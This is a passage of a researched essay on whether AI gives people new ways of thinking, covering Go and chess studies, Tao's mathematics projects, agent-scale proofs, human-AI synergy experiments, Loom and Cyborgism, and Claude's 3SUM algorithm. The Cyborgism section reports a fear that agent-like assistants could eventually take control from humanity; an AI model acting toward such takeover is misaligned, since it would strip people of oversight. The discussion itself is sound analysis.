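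- They added 600,000 machine moves to the record, dated just before the change, so that copied novelties would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Constant help from a machine can't be either, because professionals play their official games without one. This amounts to Krakauer's test of taking the tool away.

*How AI changed the way Go players think*, a report by Digital Watch, is less flattering. It claims that professionals replicate the machine's moves rather than develop their own style, and that the top player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices over 37 per cent of the time. But a match rate alone is weak evidence of where a player got a move. A similar share of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's, and most of those data come from before KataGo existed, though the two figures may cover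 different parts of the game.

There is good evidence that players copy in the corners of the board, where they have long followed standard sequences. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the first eight moves of corner exchanges in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence after 2017 had almost never appeared before, and it soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. Previously popular sequences rapidly fell out of use. Players also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later, less predictable part of the game.

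Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, disputes that AI revolutionized go. In more than 118,000 games going back to 1600, Beheim found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly, and that a much larger burst of new openings came in the early twentieth century. Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Beheim focuses on the first two moves, when the board is nearly empty and there are few sensible choices. Professionals could keep those moves and still change nearly everything that follows.

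Newer work makes the timing less clear. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how entangled positions are, or how far a single move can affect several groups of stones and disputed areas at once. Entanglement in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. The rise isn't just a sign of better play, because higher-ranked players have less entangled games than lower-ranked ones. Professionals' positions are now almost as entangled as those of the engines, though professionals make more mistakes as the fights accumulate.

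Cerioli and colleagues interpret this rise as humans learning from AI, and link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. But in 2008 no program could beat a top professional on equal terms, so players could probably learn little about whole-board strategy from these programs. Something else may have started the change, and AlphaGo may then have accelerated it. Each point on their graph covers about four years and 150 games, which is too coarse to tell whether this is what happened.

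### Whether players would have got there anyway

If people can learn an idea from a machine, that idea is not beyond human thought. Schut and colleagues selected for learnable ideas by showing grandmasters only concepts that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn. Such evidence can support the claim that people are working with new concepts. Whether they have also made a qualitative gain depends on how long they would have taken to find the concepts themselves.

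Go players have changed their game without machines. In the autumn of 1933, two young professionals, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, launched an opening style that stressed speed, scale and the centre of the board. According to *Shinfuseki* (Rapley, 2025), game records and writing from the time show that events were more complex than the usual story of a revolution, but nobody doubts that people invented the style. This episode could be cited to argue that AI only made the next such change happen sooner.

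However, the measured quality of professional play hardly rose in the 66 years from 1950 to 2016, even though hundreds of talented people worked on it full-time, with prize money for anyone who found something better. It is hard to think of a research field with a longer test of what people can find unaided. It therefore seems unlikely that the players were about to make the progress of the next five years on their own.

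Players may have had some of the missing ideas without being able to tell that they were good. Shin and colleagues noticed that the first ten moves got slightly better in the 1980s and then worse again, and suggest that players may have found better openings but abandoned them because they couldn't appreciate their value. Beheim describes a move that grew more popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. It vanished from professional play after Go Seigen, a revered player, criticised it in 1996. Players may rely on a famous player's opinion when nobody can measure the quality of a move.

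KataGo can estimate the value of any move in seconds. A professional can now test an unusual idea within hours, when it might once have taken years of tournament games. This would explain why players improved even where they did not follow the machine's choice. It would also mean that part of the gain came from fast, reliable feedback, with people still supplying some of the ideas. That is closer to faster learning than to a new concept, but it may also be a qualitative gain, because nobody had made the same progress in 66 years.

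In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) used a controlled experiment to test what people would have found without AI. Participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each move. Those who always took the best reward available could earn at most 2,000 points (ten gains of 200). But accepting three losses of 50 at the start gave them access to moves worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650.

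Brinkmann and colleagues divided participants into 30 groups of five generations, with eight players in each generation. From the second generation on, players could choose a player from the previous generation, watch that player's moves and copy them. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had trained on a thousand networks, while the people in that generation had practised on six.

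In the groups without programs, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups that started with programs, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of them people were still passing it on in the last generation, after the programs had gone. Between 30 and 50 per cent of these groups' later players also described the strategy in writing, so they had not just memorised a path. Memorising one would not have helped anyway, because every network was different.

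The experiment cleanly separates discovering an idea from learning it. It is weaker as evidence of a new kind of thinking, because people already know about accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they pay for a training course. The participants didn't suspect that this familiar idea applied to the puzzle, and they had only a few minutes to realize it. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the puzzle carefully to get this result. In pilot versions, people either found the simple strategies by themselves or could not learn the complicated ones.

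They conclude that a machine's discovery will last among people only if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and recognisably better. Improvements are unusually easy to recognise in games, because games have winners. Brinkmann and colleagues call games a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems. They contrast games with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which performs at a superhuman level but has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. By Carter and Nielsen's distinction, biologists have outsourced the problem.

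The evidence that AI changes how people think is fairly good in Go, suggestive in chess and thin elsewhere. There is also a reasonable case that Go players would have needed decades to make the same progress without AI. There is no similar case for chess, because the test with grandmasters did not measure how long they would have needed without AlphaZero.

### What a chat window adds

Most people now use AI through chat, where they can ask for explanations that Go programs didn't give. Choi and colleagues found that the strongest Go professionals changed their corner play more than the weakest did. They think this is because a Go program rates moves without explaining them, so only an expert can work out the reasons. Models can now justify their moves in English, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), and this might let weaker players learn what only the best could work out before. A chat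 user can also ask what would have happened after a different move. Schut and colleagues wanted to add that kind of questioning to their teaching method.

By Carter and Nielsen's standard, though, a chat window offers little. The user types a question and reads an answer, which is the usual form of outsourcing. Chat has no equivalent of the boldness slider, and the user can't see or adjust the representations inside the model. Nielsen points out that someone who masters Photoshop has learned a lot about manipulating images, while someone can master Microsoft Word and still write badly. Chat is more like Word, because a person can become very good at asking for things without learning any new ideas about the subject.

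Schut and colleagues note that any description of a new concept will resemble existing ones because it has to use existing words, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. "Provoke a weakness, then sacrifice the queen" is a fair description of AlphaZero's plan with the bishop, but a strong player who read only that sentence would think the idea was already familiar. The grandmasters learned from worked examples, without any verbal explanation.

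Today's models can write software, so none of this is a limit on the models themselves. A student of economics could ask one for an interactive diagram of a market, with a slider for each assumption, and have it in minutes, whereas Carter and Nielsen's font tool needed a specially trained network and a hand-built interface. But Feynman's contribution was choosing the right thing to draw, and the student still has to do that, as well as know that a diagram would help.

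## Research at a scale no group of people could manage

AI can also make new work possible without giving anyone a new concept. Suppose a labour economist wants to know how many studies of the minimum wage checked whether firms had cut hours instead of jobs. If there are 20,000 papers and each takes an hour to read, reading them all would take her ten working years, so she reads a few dozen and trusts a review article for the rest. Nobody has designed a good procedure for reading all 20,000 to answer one small question, because nobody could have used it.

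Such procedures become worth designing once competent attention costs a few dollars an hour and anyone can copy it thousands of times. In September 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that work on a task with little supervision) wrote about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, while solving a problem about fluids. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens from GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI sells, would cost $15 million. At that rate, the group's output would have cost $6.5 million, or about $7 for each hour an agent ran. This is a rough guide because the agents used an unreleased model whose running costs are unknown.

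Cheap copies of an AI model also make it sensible to attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An approach with a 1-in-1,000 chance is a poor use of a mathematician's year, but 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success (99.995 per cent). However, copies of one model are not independent. If they share a misconception that rules out the right approach, all 10,000 will fail. Someone also has to recognise any success among the failures, which is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

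Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that mathematicians can now "solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies". Mathematicians usually hear about a method when it works. By trying it on a thousand problems, they could also learn how often it fails, and on which sorts of problem. An estimate of its success rate from ten randomly chosen problems could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points, but one from a thousand would probably be within three. Tao has helped run two large trials of this approach.

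### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to study magmas, which are sets with any rule for combining two elements into one. Some magmas obey laws, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for the rule. There are 4,694 laws that use the rule at most four times. The goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

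The game of rock, paper, scissors shows how to prove that one algebraic law does not imply another. Let x ◇ y be whichever of the two wins, or the object itself if both are the same. The order doesn't matter, so the game obeys the commutative law. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock, so it breaks the associative law. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. The game's three-by-three table of results likewise shows that no law it obeys implies any law it breaks. A table that obeyed 100 of the laws and broke the other 4,594 would rule out 459,400 implications at once.

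This is why ordinary automation achieved so much. Hartnett reports in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that volunteers wrote simple Python scripts that tested millions of small tables, and within days had settled more than 99 per cent of the questions. Tables can only show that an implication is false, so for the true ones the volunteers used automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules and need no language model. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that 8,178,279 of the implications were true (counting each law's implication of itself), but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed from the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

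People did most of the work on the remaining questions. A month after the start, 238 were open. About 30 were left at the new year and four at the end of March, and the last was resolved on 14 April 2025. Perhaps two dozen false implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and its formal proof was just over 4,000 lines long.

More than fifty people contributed, and many had never met. In the Polymath Project, an earlier series of open collaborations on blogs, a moderator had to check every contribution by hand, which limited the projects' size. Tao's volunteers instead submitted proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so they did not have to trust one another's mathematics.

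Language models contributed little. They helped write software to display the results and completed some lines of code, and in one case ChatGPT guessed a set of rules that settled every implication from one law. Bolan and colleagues found that, on most of the difficult cases, the models produced no useful ideas that people had not already had. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, and the division of labour would probably be different now. Still, the project is better evidence of what scale can do than of what AI can do, because people with scripts, theorem provers and Lean could have finished nearly all of it without AI.

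The finished map let researchers ask new questions. Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the text of two laws whether one implies the other. Trained on a random 1 per cent of the answers, it got 99.3 per cent of the unseen ones right. So the form of a law carries a lot of information about what it implies, which nobody could have learned from a single pair. The network might partly have exploited chains of implications, and the project never ran a control experiment proposed to test this.

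The mathematician John Baez called the project "a colossal waste of time". Studying a dull subject exhaustively doesn't make it interesting, and abundant attention makes such studies easier to produce. But when Tao later asked Baez about "magma cohomology", a construction from the project, Baez admitted he had never seen it before. It extends an idea from a well-studied branch of algebra in which Baez is an expert.

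Automation may also have kept the project from discovering some ideas. The volunteers developed a sophisticated theory about one law, and later found small counterexamples that made it unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues note that if the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory. They suspect that people would have found more interesting proofs for some of the other questions that the theorem provers settled.

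### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Tao's other trial centred on language models. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a collection of programs that try to solve a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, a scoring program runs the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an answer within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

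Tao and his three co-authors began in January 2025 and had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems by late May. The goal in most was to find an object with the best possible score, such as the tightest packing of some shapes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and did worse on the other eight.

The improvements were mostly small. One problem is to find the smallest set of points, in a kind of finite space, that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's sets matched the previous record in the two largest terms of the formula for their size and improved only on the remainder. A second AI system then proved the formula, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

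Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thinks that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would take an expert about six years, an amount of work that a small institute could do. Each result on its own is therefore a quantitative gain. Georgiev and colleagues agree that AlphaEvolve is best at finding things "already within reach of current mathematics", and doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

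Working at this scale also did not replace expertise. AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. On one problem, it could not get near the best known construction until the mathematicians told it how small a set was possible. They did not explain how to build one, but it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the record.

The team proposes running such a system on large classes of open problems and labelling those it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". This is the part of the study closest to Tao's statistical vision, and it would give mathematicians a rough measure of difficulty before they choose what to work on. The 67 problems can't provide that measure yet, because the team picked problems that suited the system, tried some only briefly, and knew more about some areas than others. The success rate of 23 in 67 is therefore weak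 evidence about mathematics in general.

Comparing many cases can also raise a question nobody had asked. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians wanted to find especially complicated structures among the ways of reordering *n* objects. AlphaEvolve worked on dozens of values of *n* overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that when *n* was a power of two, such as 16, the program shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians worked out why and found enormous higher-dimensional cubes they had not been looking for. One of them, Geordie Williamson, said the structure had been in front of them for 50 years. He also said that older machine-learning methods had led to similar surprises, but that an experiment that took two weeks two years ago now takes 20 minutes.

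### The Navier–Stokes agents and 440 years of work

The problem that OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. The agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

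OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems at once, asking some groups to prove a statement and others to disprove it. OpenAI also gave them easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. From time to time, it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

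Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours. This is an upper estimate, because many of the agents joined partway through. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work as many hours.

An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, though. The 130 billion tokens are very roughly 100 billion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to read them. Much of that text was presumably repetition and dead ends that a good mathematician would have skipped.

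Hiring 440 mathematicians to do the same work in a year would have cost $66 million at $150,000 each, much more than the agents but far less than a large physics experiment. It would have been harder to find 440 people with the right knowledge and persuade them to try the right approach than to pay them. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers were using computer simulations. The proof relied heavily on a different strategy from Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who were oddballs in the field.

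The 440 people also couldn't have shared what they learned as quickly. If each of them needed three weeks to master the Euler proof, that alone would have taken the team about 25 person-years. A number theorist would need much longer to become useful on fluids, whereas OpenAI could reassign its agents by giving them a new prompt. But agents have coordination problems too. A team of 440 people contains 96,580 possible pairs, while 10,000 agents make about 50 million. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages on this problem. People from different universities would also have brought different hunches, while OpenAI had to encourage its copies to try different approaches.

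The problem may not have needed so many agents. The 100 that solved the Euler problem used about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year, with help from language models, and by late August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

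Running 100 agents for a year would be a fairer test of scale, since that also comes to about 880,000 agent-hours. If they found the proof too, then using 10,000 agents only saved a year. Until someone tries this, the result is good evidence that scale can save a great deal of time, but weak evidence that only a huge group could have succeeded. The work was also mostly automation, since people chose the problems and moved the agents around but took little part in the mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work is closer to augmentation.

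### An enzyme system that two teams found

Biology offers another case in which a smaller team might have made the same discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, equivalent to at most ten working years by the same arithmetic. They found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses. It centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and has repeated sequences nearby like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats by eye. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's scientists provided "only high-level direction".

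*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

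If the two findings are the same, a university team could make this discovery without 950 agents, and the agents may only have been faster. This would still be an imperfect comparison with unaided people, because the Copenhagen team also used Claude and nobody has said how much it helped them.

### When a sample would do as well

A doctor could treat ten thousand patients without noticing that smokers get lung cancer more often. A colleague with all ten thousand records could find this out in an afternoon, even if she had never treated anyone. Her work is of a different kind because she studies the population, and no single patient's record contains the answer. Similarly, solving a thousand problems and publishing each solution separately is only more of the same work, but comparing the solutions is a new kind of work.

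That comparison has to include the failures, because nobody can calculate a success rate from successes alone. Tao warns that AI's results in mathematics are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". OpenAI's agents must have left a record of thousands of failed approaches to Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI released only the proof. Mathematicians who studied which approaches failed, and how far each one got, might learn something that isn't in the proof.

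Researchers also need enough comparable problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) argues that AI now solves open problems so quickly that testing new systems requires a scalable supply of unsolved ones. The problems must be worth solving, and a program must be able to check the answers. The Equational Theories Project could generate its questions from a definition, but few other fields allow this.

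People can often answer a question about a whole population by studying a sample. The labour economist could read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 papers in half a year, which would give her the proportion that checked for shorter hours to within about three percentage points. AI would save her that half-year, which is a quantitative gain. Similarly, the neural network needed only 1 per cent of the answers about magmas to predict nearly all the others.

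Samples are much less useful for finding rare cases. About two dozen of the 22 million implications needed new constructions, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. The volunteers found them by settling everything else. If the economist wanted the one paper in 20,000 that followed the same workers for thirty years, and its title and abstract did not mention this, she or a machine would have to read nearly all the papers.

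## People and models thinking together

OpenAI's agents did nearly all of the mathematics on the Navier–Stokes problem by themselves. Licklider had hoped instead that a person and a machine would work through a problem together and get further than either could alone. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test the person, the machine and the pair separately.

### How a person can gain while the pair loses

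Suppose a person answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, an AI system answers 80, and the person answers 75 with the system's help. The person has gained 15 points, but someone who only wanted correct answers would do better using the AI alone. Human-AI synergy means the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so this pair would need more than 80.

A person who gets 60 of 100 questions right alone might work with an AI that gets 80 right. The pair would score 75 if the person overruled the AI on 12 questions it had right and corrected 7 it had wrong. How far the pair can beat the AI's score depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 8 questions (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08), and a person who always knew whose answer to trust would score 92. If the person is only ever right when the AI is also right, even perfect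 judgement can't get the pair past 80.

People working with an AI are sometimes more accurate than either alone, and sometimes less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When the same experimenters asked people to identify birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

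A pair can show synergy without making a qualitative gain, since an expert birdwatcher could probably match the pair's 90 per cent without any AI. A pair might also do a task that neither member can do alone, which leaves no individual scores to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues needed scores for the person, the AI and the pair, so their analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, which are the tasks where a qualitative gain is most likely.

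### What experiments with pairs have found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better.

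The pair did worse than its better member when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but better when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The creation figure comes from only 34 results and could easily be zero, but the gap between the two kinds of task is larger than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues think that in creative work the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the AI recommended a complete answer and the person made the final choice. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task.

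*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that pairs were improving. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the figures. Across 420 papers, pairs again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments). Only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. The analysis also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, few of which are likely to have used models from 2026.

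These averages mostly describe simple arrangements, and others may work better. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did relatively well when the person and the AI took different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers behind the 2024 result and found tentative signs that pairs did better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't.

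It is also hard to tell when a person knows better than the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9 per cent. People and the model tended to fail on the same questions: the people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of them, compared with about 15.5 per cent if their mistakes had been unrelated. Always trusting the right source would still have raised the score to about 78 per cent, but the combined system reached only 69.3 because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Similarly, no combination tested in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) beat the better of two models, which scored 53.4 per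 cent, though always trusting the right source would have given 70.4.

Combining separate opinions works better in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. They achieved this synergy without having to think together.

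Conversation with an AI may add something that combining opinions does not. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the people got 55.5 per cent right, the small model Llama-3.1-8B got 39, and GPT-4o got 71. Talking to Llama raised people's scores by an estimated 16 points and GPT-4o by 24, so each pair did better than either member alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. In an older experiment, where people saw the AI's advice but could not reply, they did worse than people without AI on every question that the AI got wrong.

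This is the best evidence here that talking to a model can produce answers that neither the person nor the model had at the start. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a person could add at most three points to the score of a model that gets 97 per cent. A conversation also gives the model several attempts at a question, so a fairer comparison would be with a model that checks and revises its own answers.

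Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, but were no better on their own. The design of the tool probably matters too. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that present users with questions or challenges as they work towards their own solution. Someone who starts from a model's finished answer has to reason backwards from it, and may rely on it too much.

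### Human-computer teams in chess

People and computers have long played chess as teams. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match in León against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Riedl and Weidmann saw a similar effect in their experiment, where AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak solvers by about 59 per cent.

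In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Cramton, the stronger of the two, was rated 1,685. Playing alone against a typical grandmaster rated 2,500, he could have expected to score about one point in a hundred games. Kasparov later wrote that even Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had been no match for a strong player with a laptop.

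Teams could beat engines (chess-playing programs) because the engines of the time had weaknesses that people could recognise. The engines rarely missed a short tactical sequence, but they evaluated blocked positions poorly, as well as slow plans that paid off only after more moves than they could search. Different engines also made different mistakes. A person who knew this could compare several engines, notice when their recommendations differed, and spend the available time on the sequence of moves that mattered. Cramton and Stephen were more skilled at using engines in this way than at playing chess.

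Engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one during an ordinary game will usually choose a worse move. The best place to look for a human contribution is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. They choose the openings, decide which lines deserve more computer time, and look for positions the engine may be misjudging. But nearly all games at the highest level are now draws. People may have little left to add, or chess may be a draw when both sides play almost perfectly, in which case even a useful contribution would rarely win a game.

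### Cyborgism

Unlike a chess player, who wants to win, a researcher may change goals as the work goes on. In 2023 *Cyborgism*, an essay by Nicholas Kees and a writer who goes by Janus, proposed a much closer partnership for that kind of work. They wanted to help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. They thought speeding up existing work would bring only limited gains, and hoped for "unprecedented forms of cognitive work".

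They proposed working with base models, which are trained only to continue a text. Given half an essay, a base model writes a plausible second half, and a different one if asked again. AI companies train these models further to make assistants such as ChatGPT, which follow instructions and stay on topic.

Kees and Janus opposed turning base models into agent-like research assistants, partly because they thought it was dangerous. Base models have no goals of their own, lose coherence over long texts, drift away from reality and behave erratically. Fixing these faults also supplies the missing parts of an autonomous agent, and they feared that such agents would eventually take control from humanity. They expected assistants to become really useful only shortly before they became dangerous.

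They also argued that the extra training narrows what a model will write. A company with millions of customers needs to avoid bad answers, but a researcher who reads twenty continuations and keeps one cares only about the best. Erratic output helps that researcher, as long as a person supplies the goals and direction.

Janus built Loom, a tool for writing with a language model. The user writes an opening and the model produces several continuations. The user picks one, perhaps changes a word, and asks for several continuations of that. Loom keeps the rejected continuations as branches of a tree, so the user can go back and follow any of them. After ten choices among five continuations, the user has taken one of nearly ten million possible routes (5<sup>10</sup>) and read only fifty short passages. Janus usually went less than a paragraph between choices, sometimes generated as many as a hundred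 continuations, and wrote very little by hand. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages.

Janus used GPT-3 to explore new ways of describing alignment problems and to debate ideas with simulated researchers. When a collaborator suggested an idea, Janus could often reply that GPT-3 had already produced it. But Janus says GPT-3 was too weak to be "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The main benefit was a better understanding of language models. In 2020 Janus wrote about getting models to reason step by step, about two years before the technique became widely known. This is one enthusiast's account, and anyone who spent hours a day with GPT-3 for six months might have learned as much without Loom.

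One reader objected that the person would remain the slow part of the system, and would have been surprised if research became even 50 per cent faster. This is a reason to doubt a large speedup, but slow work can still involve new kinds of thinking. Other readers asked how anyone could tell whether the person was still in control. Loom's users choose mainly among continuations that the model offers, so the model also influences the direction of the text. A user who approves one passage after another with no idea where the text should go is closer to a reader than an author, and is hardly being augmented.

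Some readers worried about the user's health. One had tried something similar and described losing the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. That reader warned others about lost sleep and despair. Janus agreed that only psychologically resilient people should work this way.

### What two theorists added to Claude's algorithm

Much of the recent progress in mathematics has come from the kind of agent that Kees and Janus argued against. A case from October 2026 shows what people can contribute after a model has found the main idea.

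The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. For decades no one found a method with a lower exponent, and many theorists assumed that none existed. They assumed much the same about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, where the textbook exponent is 3.

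*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. The algorithm has little practical use, since even with no overhead it would save less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. But theorists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems could not be solved faster.

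Claude's algorithm multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, but calculates only some of the entries in the result. The usual fast methods calculate every entry. Claude's algorithm adapts a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Schönhage had published a year earlier, and skips most of the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They were close to the idea, and someone might eventually have tried Schönhage's identity, although it and Coppersmith's method had already been in print for more than forty years.

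Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and applied it to other problems. They could apply it elsewhere because theorists had spent decades proving links between problems. For example, theorists had shown how to turn any 3SUM problem into a set of problems about finding triangles in networks. A faster method for the triangle problem would therefore give a faster method for 3SUM, which theorists took as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. When Claude found a faster method for one version of the triangle problem, theorists could use the same proof to solve 3SUM faster. Other links gave faster methods for problems such as comparing tree-shaped data, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

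Much of the algorithm's importance therefore came from work people had done, mostly before Claude found it. Simplifying the algorithm also made it easier to learn. A theorist who understands it can look for unnecessary work in other fast methods and try to remove it. In Carter and Nielsen's terms, the discovery was cognitive outsourcing, but the explanation may lead to cognitive transformation. It is less clear that the later work needed people. A model that can find the algorithm can probably also adapt known proofs, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

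In *The QMA Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a project in which people did more of the work. Aaronson asked a colleague whether a new result in quantum computing was the best that existing techniques allowed. They proved that it was, using a key technical step from AI.

### If the AI could have done it alone

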